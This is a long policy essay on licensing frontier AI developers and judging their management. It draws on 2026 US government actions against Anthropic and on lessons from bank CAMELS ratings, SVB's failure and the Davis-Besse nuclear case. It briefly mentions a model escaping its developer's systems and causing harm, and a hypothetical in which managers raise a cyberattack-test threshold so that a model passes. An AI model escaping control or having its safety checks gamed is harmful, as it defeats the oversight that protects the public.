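The argument about power starts from the fact that the standard is vague. Almost any chief executive has made a decision that a hostile official could describe as poor judgement. In 2023, under a Democratic president, Americans for Prosperity asked whether a conservative search engine called Tusk would get a licence for its chatbot. In 2026, under a Republican president, the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, imagined the government giving the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats.

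The think tank was responding to events that began on 2 June 2026 with a White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. A developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would help officials choose those partners. The director of the NSA would use a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models were powerful enough to qualify. The order added that nothing in the section on the framework authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray read this as reinforcing the administration's commitment to voluntary cooperation.

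Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models away from the public. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which Altman called "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, although Congress never enacted one. It argues that after seeing what happened to Anthropic, developers could no longer treat a government request as optional.

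The administration finished the framework by the start of August but did not publish it. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that outsiders still did not know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies had to release the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part. This secrecy makes favouritism very hard to detect, because a developer treated worse than a rival has no published standard to cite.

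The framework also lends some support to the argument about entry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian report relaying Axios. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies outside the briefings might have to decide whether to join without seeing the terms. But the big developers did not all want the same thing. The Washington Times (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the June order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run two of OpenAI's largest competitors, reportedly opposed an earlier draft.

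The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to define this power in law and limit it, by making it temporary and requiring disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. A supporter of licensing could accept most of this.

A fitness test would extend the government's influence from AI models to the people who run the companies, in whom politicians already take an interest. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, amid reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. He returned 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied the board directly, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Nvidia had needed a regulator's approval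 for its chief executive, a president could have pressed the regulator instead, to clear an ally or reject a critic. Jayapal's framework would involve politicians more openly, because members of Congress would vote on each large company's charter.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The two sides then failed to agree on how the department could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance within the United States.

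In February 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The designation lets the defence department remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

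The department had relied on two legal powers, and Anthropic challenged their use in different courts. In August a judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing military work. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering a further appeal.

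Opponents of licensing can cite Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk as evidence of how officials treat a company that argues with them. Anthropic lost its defence work but was not barred from working for the rest of the federal government or for private customers, whereas losing a licence would have closed the business. A fitness test would also give a hostile official more grounds for acting against a company, because a regulator assessing integrity has to consider motives, as the tribunal did with Jes Staley. In the designation case, the appeals judges said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

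Supporters of licensing can reply that the government did all this without a licensing law. Anthropic had been open about its restrictions, and the dissenting judge thought honestly enforcing them was no reason to blacklist a contractor. A regulator that valued candour would have had to count this openness in the company's favour. A rule protecting lawful opinions, like the FCA's, would have made it harder to punish the company for its criticism.

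The comparison gives only limited support to either side. The department was acting partly as a customer, and a customer may reject a supplier for reasons that would be improper for a regulator. But an ordinary customer cannot tell other companies which software to use, even for work on a shared contract, unless those companies agree.

### Whether anyone knows which governance is safer

An honest and impartial regulator could still choose the wrong test. Ball observes that regulating frontier AI means answering questions that currently have no good answers. How a developer's board should be designed is probably one of them. Directors who are independent of the chief executive might understand the technology less well and miss a danger that an insider would notice, even though independence may seem an obvious requirement.

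Experience may not settle such questions soon. Suppose one kind of board halves the yearly chance of a serious accident, from 4% to 2%. Three developers adopt it, three others keep the usual kind, and a researcher counts the accidents over ten years. Each group has 30 years of operation in total, so she should expect 0.6 accidents in the safer group and 1.2 in the other. If accidents happen independently, there is a 49% chance that the safer group will have at least as many as the other, so she would learn almost nothing from the count. Near misses would provide more data, but a well-run firm might report more of them because its staff look harder for them.

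Without better evidence, a regulator would probably borrow its requirements from banks or from the best-known developers. New firms would then copy those arrangements to get a licence, and a founder with a better idea would have to persuade officials to make an exception. Ball suggests that AI agents may also change how companies are best organised, much as the railway and the telegraph led to the modern corporation with its layers of managers. A test based on today's boards could then hinder safer ways of organising a company.

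This argument is strong against detailed requirements such as Jayapal's board seats, because nobody has shown that a union representative on the board makes a model less likely to help someone build a weapon. The argument is much weaker against a test of honesty. A regulator can know, without a theory of the ideal board, that a chief executive who falsifies incident reports will make every other safeguard less reliable.

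### Private certification instead of a licence

Ball co-wrote the case for entity-based regulation, but he does not want a government agency to have a monopoly on overseeing developers. He argues that agencies are slow to adopt new technology and that Congress may underfund them. He cites the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. The bureau was short of funds and used outdated computer systems despite support from both parties.

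Under his plan, a government commission would license several private bodies, which would each write safety standards and audit their clients once a year. A developer could choose one of these bodies or stay out. If a developer joined and met the standards, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue it in tort, the law of wrongful injury. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if one escaped from its systems and caused harm.

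Developers might choose the most lenient certifying body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and all of its clients would lose their protection from lawsuits at once. This might work well with dozens of developers, but there are only about five at the frontier. One body could easily certify three of them, and the commission might hesitate to remove protection from most of the industry because one client failed.

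The plan would let a firm operate without a government test of its managers, but somebody would still have to judge honesty. The commission would decide whether each private body was credible and independent of the industry, and a court might have to decide after an accident whether the developer had been deceitful. A dishonest chief executive could decline to join and keep training models. The FRONTIER Act would remove that option for the largest developers by making private verification compulsory.

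### Limiting the licence and the officials

Supporters of licensing can answer much of the argument about entry by covering only very large firms. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of powerful AI systems, has similar thresholds. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where the operator offers it to others, it earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A developer with $500 million in revenue could pay the hypothetical $20 million compliance bill with 4% of that revenue.

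But high thresholds strengthen another of Wheeler's objections, which is that anyone can download an open model and modify it. He compares people who would do so under a licensing scheme to pirate broadcasters, such as one the FCC traced to a laptop and a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler therefore wants behavioural standards for everybody who offers AI, and a new federal agency to enforce them. He calls Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea" because it included standards and an agency as well as a licence. He objects to relying on licences for a few large companies, so a licence for the largest developers could accompany the general rules he wants, although he would still expect it to favour incumbents.

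Published criteria would reduce the danger of abuse. Developers could at least read them before applying, which companies outside the briefings could not do under the August framework. The FCA's criteria are not exhaustive, so a law for AI developers might need to be stricter, for example by limiting refusals to listed grounds, such as a fraud conviction, a proven lie to a regulator or a concealed owner, and requiring officials to give written reasons. A short list would let some unsuitable people through, including any who had never been caught, but that may be acceptable because it would also make it harder to exclude a critic.

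The events of 2026 also show that officials can exercise discretion without a licensing law. They used export controls and private requests, under standards the public could not read. A licensing law would not automatically replace those methods, so a president could threaten a developer's licence as well as its exports. Anthropic's draft bill is meant to prevent this by barring every federal agency except the Commerce Department from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts. A fitness law would need a similar limit. That limit would not have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which could still have refused to buy Claude.

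## Whether supervisors can judge bank management before a failure

American bank examiners have graded bank managers since 1979, so there is far more evidence about judging managers in banking than in AI. This evidence suggests examiners can often recognise weak management while a bank still looks healthy, but are worse at judging how dangerous the weakness is and at getting the bank to correct it in time.

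### How the CAMELS ratings work

Supervisors test a new bank before it has any record to judge. Once it opens, they usually rate it every year on six components, abbreviated as CAMELS: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They score each component and the bank as a whole from 1 (best) to 5.

Five of the components rest largely on figures. Capital, for example, is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, and liquidity is the cash a bank can raise quickly if depositors want their money back. The management mark depends much more on the examiner's opinion. Examiners consider how well the board oversees the bank, whether accurate reports reach the directors, and whether audits and internal controls work. They also ask whether one person dominates the board, whether the bank could replace its senior managers if they left, and whether it has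 dealt with earlier criticisms.

Examiners may give a bank an overall mark of 3 if it has a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, even though those marks average about 2.2. Under the current rules, they are to give management "special consideration", according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

A low mark has consequences even if the bank has lost no money. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, explains that supervisors will at least expect a plan for improvement, and may take formal action. The bank may also have to pay more for deposit insurance and seek approval for new directors and senior managers. A management mark of 3 or worse normally costs the bank its "well managed" status, which it needs to make some acquisitions without prior approval. But a low mark alone does not remove anyone from their job or close the bank.

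Supervisors tell a bank its ratings but keep them from the public. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks therefore generally cannot challenge them publicly. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to learn how accurate the ratings are, except when a bank fails and the government publishes the files.

### Silicon Valley Bank from 2017 to 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups and their investors, quadrupled in size within a few years and had more than $200 billion in assets by the end of 2021. It put much of the new money into long-dated bonds that the US government issued or backed. These were very unlikely to default, but their market value would fall if interest rates rose. Tarullo, a law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, gives their average duration as 6.2 years, so each percentage-point rise in rates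 would cut their value by roughly 6%.

From 2017 to 2021 the Federal Reserve's examiners rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory, although they repeatedly noted weaknesses in how it handled risk. In November 2021 they issued six written criticisms of its liquidity management, called findings, which the bank had to address.

The warnings became more serious in 2022. The chief risk officer gave up the role in April, and SVB had no replacement until January 2023. In May, examiners criticised the board's oversight, the risk-management programme and the internal audit department. In July, SVB's own stress test showed that it lacked the liquid assets the rules required to cover 30 days of withdrawals. Tarullo thinks supervisors may have accepted the managers' explanation that the shortfall was "operational" and not real.

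In August 2022 the examiners lowered the management mark from 2 to 3 and gave SVB's parent company a poor rating for governance and controls. They then began to draft an informal agreement on what SVB had to correct, and in November they issued a finding about how it managed the risk from rising interest rates. They had not finished the agreement when the bank failed, almost seven months after the August ratings.

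SVB's managers had meanwhile given up the hedges that would have protected the bank against higher rates. When the bank's models produced bad results for liquidity and interest-rate risk, the managers changed the models' assumptions instead of the bank's practices. Tarullo says it is hard to imagine a "redder flag" for supervisors.

At the end of 2022 SVB reported equity of $15 billion, but this would have been minus $3 billion if it had valued all its bonds at market prices. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry.

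On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and was trying to raise capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March. That evening the bank told regulators that it expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it on 10 March. It still had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

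### What went wrong in the supervision

The Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct that April. It blamed SVB's board and managers first, but also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough when they did identify problems.

About nine months before SVB failed, examiners wrote that its management was weak. Its reported capital was still well above the legal minimum at the time. That figure made the bank look sound because the rules let a bank of its size leave out most of its losses on bonds.

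The failure to act is the easiest to see. A preliminary review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that regulators had identified problems at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) but had not escalated their response in time. In 2024 the GAO asked Congress to consider triggers for early action based on unsafe practices. Existing law obliges regulators to act only once a bank's capital has fallen, which may be too late, as it would have been at SVB.

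But quicker action on the findings might not have saved SVB. Tarullo concludes from the published files that supervisors concentrated almost entirely on the bank's process for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to its actual position. The files do not show that they understood how much damage rising rates could do to its bonds. SVB could have resolved many of the findings by promptly hiring a risk officer and rewriting its procedures, and still owned the same bonds. The more basic failure, therefore, was that supervisors noticed weak managers and a risky balance sheet but did not work out what the two could do together.

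A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong, but the official accounts do not establish who was responsible. Tarullo notes that they contain little about the discussions among supervisors, so a junior examiner may have raised the right concern and been overruled.

The reviews also disagree somewhat about the underlying cause. KQED reported that the Federal Reserve's review blamed rules that were loosened in 2019 for all but the largest banks, and a change of culture that made supervisors less assertive. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called the review's conclusions about the change of culture its most interesting but also its vaguest.

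Tarullo thinks the problem goes deeper, because the shortcomings continued under appointees of both parties. He argues that almost nobody lobbies for stricter supervision in good times, because households and businesses want credit. In 2006, for example, members of Congress from both parties attacked proposed guidance on commercial property lending. Over 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. AI developers' customers may want the next model as much as borrowers want credit, and be as unlikely to ask for stricter supervision.

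He also warns against reading too much into SVB. The public usually sees supervisors' files only after a bank has failed, when any delay looks foolish, and nobody publishes a list of the banks that survived because an examiner made them replace a bad manager.

### Whether the ratings predict trouble

One way around this problem is to study many banks at once and test whether examiners' ratings help to predict failures after accounting for public financial figures. If they do not, reading the published accounts would predict failures just as well.

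Supervisors' ratings do seem to help predict bank failures. In its notice about changing the ratings, the council of US bank regulators cites Correia and colleagues (2025), who found the ratings more informative about failure than balance-sheet figures alone. Most of the broader studies Tarullo reviews also suggest that supervision has made banks safer, but he is not convinced that it can deal with serious weaknesses at banks that comply with the rules.

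Examiners' ratings of banks become less useful as they age. In a 1998 study of American banks in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther compared these ratings with a statistical model based on published accounts. The model usually predicted bank survival better if more than two quarters had passed since the last examination. In 1999 Beverly Hirtle and Jose Lopez found that information from examinations could remain useful for 6 to 12 quarters. The two results are compatible, because an old rating can be a worse predictor than recent accounts but still improve a forecast that uses both.

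These studies mostly concern the overall mark, which the management mark strongly influences, so the management mark probably contributes to the forecasts. But part of its apparent success may come from examiners marking managers down after seeing bad figures, in which case it would add little to what the accounts already showed.

A weak management mark would be a poor reason to close a bank, even if it predicted failure well. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks will fail in the next two years. Examiners give weak marks to 8 of those 10 and to 99 of the other 990. A bank with a weak mark is then about 7.5 times as likely to fail as the average bank, so examiners have good reason to look at it more closely. But only 8 of the 107 banks with weak marks will fail, so withdrawing all 107 licences would close 99 banks that would have survived.

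Some of the 99 might have survived only because the weak mark made them improve. The better supervisors are at correcting weak management, the worse the mark will look as a predictor, because fewer of the banks they criticise will fail. To measure the effect of supervision, researchers need cases in which it changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' condition. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied one such case. In 1983, a regional regulator of savings institutions moved its office from Little Rock to Dallas and lost many of its examiners, and the institutions it supervised then took more risk.

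### Whether two examiners would agree

A fair test of managers should give the same result whoever applies it. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi tested this in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), using bank ratings from 1996 to 2011. At many state-chartered banks, state and federal examiners take turns on a timetable the bank does not choose, so the researchers could compare the ratings both gave to the same bank under the same rules.

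Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, and state examiners reversed some of these downgrades when their turn came. Banks in states with more lenient examiners tended to fail more often, which suggests the federal examiners were not simply being too harsh. The researchers found that state examiners gave more weight to local economic conditions and, to some extent, had fewer resources. They found no evidence that state examiners went easy on banks in the hope of a job.

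Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026), whom Tarullo quotes, found from confidential ratings that examiners also became stricter after periods of stress and more lenient when the economy was expanding. A manager's rating therefore depends partly on when the examiner visits, and the same chief executive could be judged fit to run a bank in a boom and unfit in a recession. That is hard to justify, especially since banks tend to make their worst loans during booms.

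The ratings can still be useful despite these differences, since examiners can disagree about where a 2 becomes a 3 and still agree about which banks are worst. But the differences matter much more if a single rating decides whether a firm may operate. A developer that lost its licence could reasonably ask whether another team of examiners would have let it continue.

### The 2026 proposal to reduce the role of management

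On 19 May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS in 30 years. The proposal would keep the management component but narrow it, according to the Federal Register.

| | Current system | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of management in the overall mark | "Special consideration" | No special weight |
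| Ability to replace senior managers | Part of the management mark | Removed |
| Response to auditors' and supervisors' criticisms | Part of the management mark | Removed |
| Domination by one person | Part of the management mark | Kept |
| Weak risk management that does not create material financial risk | Can lead to a 3 or worse | Generally no worse than a 2 |
| Matters not on the official list | Examiners may consider them | Only if critical, in exceptional circumstances or because business practices have evolved; examiners should explain why |

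A bank could still get a 3 without material financial risk if its financial reports were unreliable, it had failed to safeguard its assets, or it had seriously broken the law. A management mark of 4 would mean that the bank might have to replace or strengthen its managers or board, and a 5 would mean that it probably would have to.

The regulators' main evidence is their own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025, which suggested that management influenced the overall mark more than any other component, particularly in recent years. The president of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said this gave management "undue weight", as American Banker's *Regulators propose CAMELS rating overhaul* reported. But the management mark should have the most influence if it is also the best predictor of trouble, and the notice includes no test of whether it is.

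The regulators also cite Kupiec and colleagues (2017), who found substantially slower loan growth at downgraded banks, even after trying to allow for other differences between them. If examiners downgrade sound banks over faulty paperwork, borrowers lose credit for no benefit. But the same slowdown would be welcome at a bank that was growing recklessly, so this evidence does not show how often examiners are wrong.

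Critics mostly object that the change would make examiners wait too long to act. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) summarises a comment arguing that financial materiality is a lagging indicator and could replace examiners' judgement about the future. Rossi (2026), in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs*, warns that regulators would miss clear signs of future problems. A letter on the website of the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) argues that banks and supervisors should deal with risks before they grow worse. The regulators concede that managers might neglect controls that no longer affected their rating, but expect the costs to be modest.

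Both sides can cite SVB. Its months without a risk officer and its 31 open findings relate closely to two of the factors that the proposal would remove. Under the new threshold, examiners could have lowered the management mark in August 2022 only by showing that weak risk management had created a material financial risk, unless an exception applied. That risk existed, but the examiners do not seem to have grasped its size, so they might have had to leave the mark at 2.

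Supporters can reply, with some justification, that the examiners missed the risk because they were too busy with procedures, and that rules focused on financial danger would have led them to the bonds. But the proposal would not make examiners better at noticing such dangers, and they could have examined the bonds under the old rules.

*Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* (Campbell, 2026) reports that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the term "material financial risk" was ambiguous. Two examiners could disagree about whether a vacant post creates a material risk and both claim to be following the text. *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* (Hill, 2026) reports that bank lobbyists went further, asking for sharper limits on downgrades and suggesting that regulators might abolish the management rating. *In the CAMELS system,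 the problem is measurement, not management* (Scott, 2026) proposes instead that regulators agree on the evidence and measures examiners should use. Scott's proposal seems the better answer to the finding that examiners disagree, although nobody yet knows whether such measures would predict failures.

Comments closed on 17 August. The council had apparently not adopted a final version by early November, when Newsroom America's list of its announcements still showed only the proposal.

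On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted a final rule in the same direction, which limits when examiners can order a bank to correct a practice. Unless the bank has broken a law, examiners must show that the practice departs from prudent standards and has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, material financial harm. The rule defines harm by reference to every CAMELS component except management, according to Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency*. Examiners can still criticise bad managers, but they must connect the criticism to the bank's finances.

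In November 2025, the Federal Reserve also changed its separate ratings for the largest banking groups. Orrick's *Fed Finalizes Changes to the Supervisory Rating Framework* lists the three components as capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A group can now have one moderately deficient rating and still count as well managed. A poor governance rating like the one SVB's parent company received in 2022 would no longer by itself stop a group from counting as well managed, although a low CAMELS rating at its bank still could.

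### What an AI regulator could use

Several of the warning signs at SVB would also be warning signs at an AI developer. Suppose a developer's risk officer leaves in April and the firm does not replace her until January, while its list of promised but unfinished fixes grows from 10 to 31. Suppose also that when a model fails a cyberattack test, managers raise the threshold so that it passes. An examiner could establish all of this from staff records, the list of unfinished fixes and the dated versions of the safety framework, without judging the chief executive's character.

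Working out how much danger these signs indicate would be harder. A bank examiner who distrusts the managers can look at the bonds, uninsured deposits and capital, and estimate how large a shock the bank could survive. SVB's examiners had those figures but used them poorly. There is no agreed figure for how much weak management an AI developer can survive. Its revenue and cash would show whether it might go bankrupt, but a very profitable developer can still have security poor enough for somebody to steal a dangerous model.

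Examiners of AI developers would therefore rely more on their own judgement than bank examiners do, and would be less able to check it. Under the 2026 banking proposal, bank examiners would have to link weak management to a material risk before giving a poor rating. A similar rule for AI could mean waiting until a model had shown dangerous capabilities or an accident had occurred. A regulator could act earlier, when a firm left a post vacant or missed a deadline to correct a problem, but it would probably punish some firms that would never have caused harm.

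Researchers have records of thousands of banks and hundreds of failures, but they still know little about the mark supervisors give to management on its own. An AI regulator would have only a handful of developers to learn from.

The regulator could at least test whether examiners agree. Two teams could examine the same developer separately, as state and federal examiners do at many banks, and each record its ratings before seeing the other's. If one team rated the developer's management a 2 and the other a 4, the rating would not be reliable enough to decide a licence. If they agreed, both could still be wrong, particularly if they had learned from the same handbook or relied on the same briefing from the developer's managers.

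## Whether regulators can assess safety culture

Since the Chernobyl accident in 1986, nuclear regulators have tried to judge how seriously a plant's managers and staff take safety. This is difficult because inspectors have no equivalent of a balance sheet to check, and a reactor can run smoothly for years while its operator neglects it. American experience suggests that officials can recognise a poor safety culture when they look for one, but at the plant that came closest to disaster they did not look until after the damage had occurred.

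### What the term means

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase *safety culture* in its 1986 report on Chernobyl. People soon used it widely without agreeing on what it meant, so the group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in an organisation and its staff, that make safety an overriding priority and give each safety problem the attention it deserves.

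Safety culture depends on both managers and staff. Managers assign responsibilities clearly, hire enough people and avoid rewarding output alone, while staff question what they are doing, take care and report mistakes. The group thought that good procedures were not enough if people followed them mechanically, as later happened at some of the Australian mines that Gunningham and Sinclair studied.

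The group argued that attitudes have visible effects, even though nobody can observe the attitudes themselves. An outsider can find out whether the board regularly discusses safety, how many repairs are overdue and how long safety systems have been out of service. The group expected every company to insist that it already did all this, so it added an appendix of more detailed questions. It intended them mainly to help organisations examine themselves, and warned against using them as a yes-or-no checklist. A regulator would need firmer grounds than the answers to these questions to refuse a licence.

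The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its own definition in the NRC's *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011). It describes the values and behaviour that result when leaders and staff are jointly committed to putting safety ahead of competing goals. The statement lists nine traits of a good safety culture:

- leaders show a commitment to safety in what they decide and do;
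- people find and correct problems promptly;
- everyone takes personal responsibility for safety;
- managers plan and control work so that it stays safe;
- the organisation looks for chances to learn;
- staff feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation;
- communication keeps its focus on safety;
- people trust and respect each other; and
- people question existing conditions and avoid complacency.

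The NRC and a panel from industry and the public agreed on the first eight traits at a workshop in 2010. NRC staff added the ninth because they were worried about complacency and because a study by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body, had found strong support for it among plant workers. INPO also found that the workshop's traits matched the results of its own safety culture survey. This suggests that the list describes something nuclear workers recognise, but it is not evidence that plants that score well have fewer accidents.

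### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked tube that passed through the lid of the reactor vessel. The tube tipped as they withdrew their equipment, so they examined the steel around it and found a hole the size of a pineapple. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel.

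Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick was still holding back the pressurised water. The lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. In a preliminary analysis, the NRC estimated that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation for Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

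The corrosion had gone on for at least four years and left many signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid off the air coolers in the reactor building 28 times, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Boric acid also clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown an NRC inspector a report with photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the lid. The inspector did not recall the report, but told investigators he would not have thought the deposits significant at the time.

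He was one of two *resident inspectors* at Davis-Besse. These are NRC officials who work permanently at a plant, and every operating American nuclear plant has at least one. The two inspectors knew about the leakage, the acid and the rust, but did not know that these could mean the lid was corroding. They assumed that the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, understood the cause and would deal with it. They had little time to investigate, since a plant typically produces several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. Their regional office was busy with plants it considered worse, and for long periods it had no senior engineer assigned to Davis-Besse.

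The NRC's limit on leaks gave false reassurance because it allowed up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources. After FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, unidentified leakage settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, several times the earlier level but well within the limit. FirstEnergy later calculated that the leak that caused the corrosion was only about 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the limit. The NRC banned any leak from the reactor vessel itself, but nobody had traced this leak to the vessel.

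In April 2000 the NRC began grading plants by colour, from green for acceptable performance through white and yellow to red. Davis-Besse received only green ratings until the discovery, and the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer under the previous system too. Because of this reputation, the NRC inspected the plant less often and asked fewer questions. A regulator that visits its best-rated firms less often saves money, but it is less likely to find out that a rating is wrong.

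### From a damaged lid to the managers

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. The task force blamed the NRC, the plant and the wider industry for not learning from earlier leaks and corrosion elsewhere. It found that the plant had failed to ensure safety problems received appropriate attention, and that the NRC had not put together what it already knew. The task force did not use the term safety culture, but its criticism of the plant closely matches the advisory group's definition.

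To trace a physical fault to a weakness in the culture, an investigator has to ask how people responded to the fault, who decided on that response, and why. The GAO's evidence shows how this works. The table's last column applies the NRC's later list of traits to each case.

| What was wrong | How the plant responded | Trait in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Boric acid kept collecting on the air coolers | Made cleaning them a routine task and did not find the leak | Questioning attitude |
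| Acid remained on the lid when the plant was shut down for refuelling | Let the restart schedule decide how much cleaning staff could do | Leaders' commitment to safety |
| Small openings made it hard to inspect the lid | Put off a modification for over a decade, mainly because of cost | Leaders' commitment to safety |
| Staff did not always record equipment faults | Often made whoever reported a fault responsible for fixing it | Finding and correcting problems |
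| A repair worker feared inhaling acid residue | Did not give him a respirator | Freedom to raise concerns |

Any one of these responses might have an innocent explanation. A manager could reasonably postpone a costly modification if other repairs were more urgent. The case against FirstEnergy's managers is that they made similar choices over many years and in different parts of the plant, usually in favour of production.

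Investigators drew this conclusion after they knew about the hole at Davis-Besse, and hindsight makes the earlier signs look more obvious than they were. Well-run plants also postpone repairs, and neither inquiry measured how often. But the other six reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked tubes too, and their operators had found the leaks, so the reactor's design does not fully explain why the leak at Davis-Besse went unnoticed for so long.

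### The decision not to judge managers

The NRC had considered assessing managers directly a few years earlier. In 1997 the GAO recommended that every inspection programme include an assessment of management's competence and performance. In *Proposed Options for Assessing the Performance and Competency of Licensee Management*, Callan (1998) gave the commissioners five options for how far NRC staff should go. These ranged from looking only at how the plant performed, without drawing conclusions about its managers, to assessing whether the managers were competent.

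The commissioners chose to continue the existing practice, in which staff inferred the quality of management from inspections, routine assessments and accident investigations. They also told staff who were trying to develop early-warning indicators not to use managers' performance or competence as an input (Hoyle, *Staff Requirements*, 1998). The decision was unanimous (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 1998). The NRC then stopped funding work on a systematic way to judge management.

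This policy depended on bad management showing up in inspection results before it caused serious damage. At Davis-Besse, the results stayed good while the lid corroded. In 2004 the GAO again recommended that the NRC develop a method for assessing safety culture. The NRC refused because it considered such assessments subjective and thought examining a company's organisation too closely would amount to managing it. The GAO replied that it wanted the NRC to watch for signs of decline, without prescribing how to run a plant.

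The GAO had the stronger argument. An inspector can report that overdue repairs have doubled in a year without taking over the running of the plant. Other countries had also gone further than the United States by then. Finland required nuclear plants to maintain an advanced safety culture and inspected how they managed safety, while Brazil, Canada, Sweden and the United Kingdom assessed plants' cultures or reviewed the operators' own assessments. But the GAO did not show that these countries had caught a failing plant earlier, so their example shows only that such assessments are possible.

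### Reopening the plant

The NRC did assess safety culture at Davis-Besse once the plant was shut down. FirstEnergy could not restart the reactor without the NRC's approval, and the panel overseeing the restart asked the company to assess its safety culture first. FirstEnergy replaced the plant's management and hired an outside firm, Performance, Safety, and Health Associates, which produced the *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003). NRC inspectors then checked whether FirstEnergy had correctly identified its management failures and whether its remedies were working.

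Staff surveys helped to delay the restart. In November 2003, about 17% of employees and contractors believed that management cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality problems. Several important departments also answered some questions more negatively than they had in March. In a February 2004 letter, the NRC (2004) accepted that FirstEnergy's measures had improved the culture overall, but it sent inspectors back to find out why those answers had worsened and would not close the relevant item on its restart checklist until it understood the reasons.

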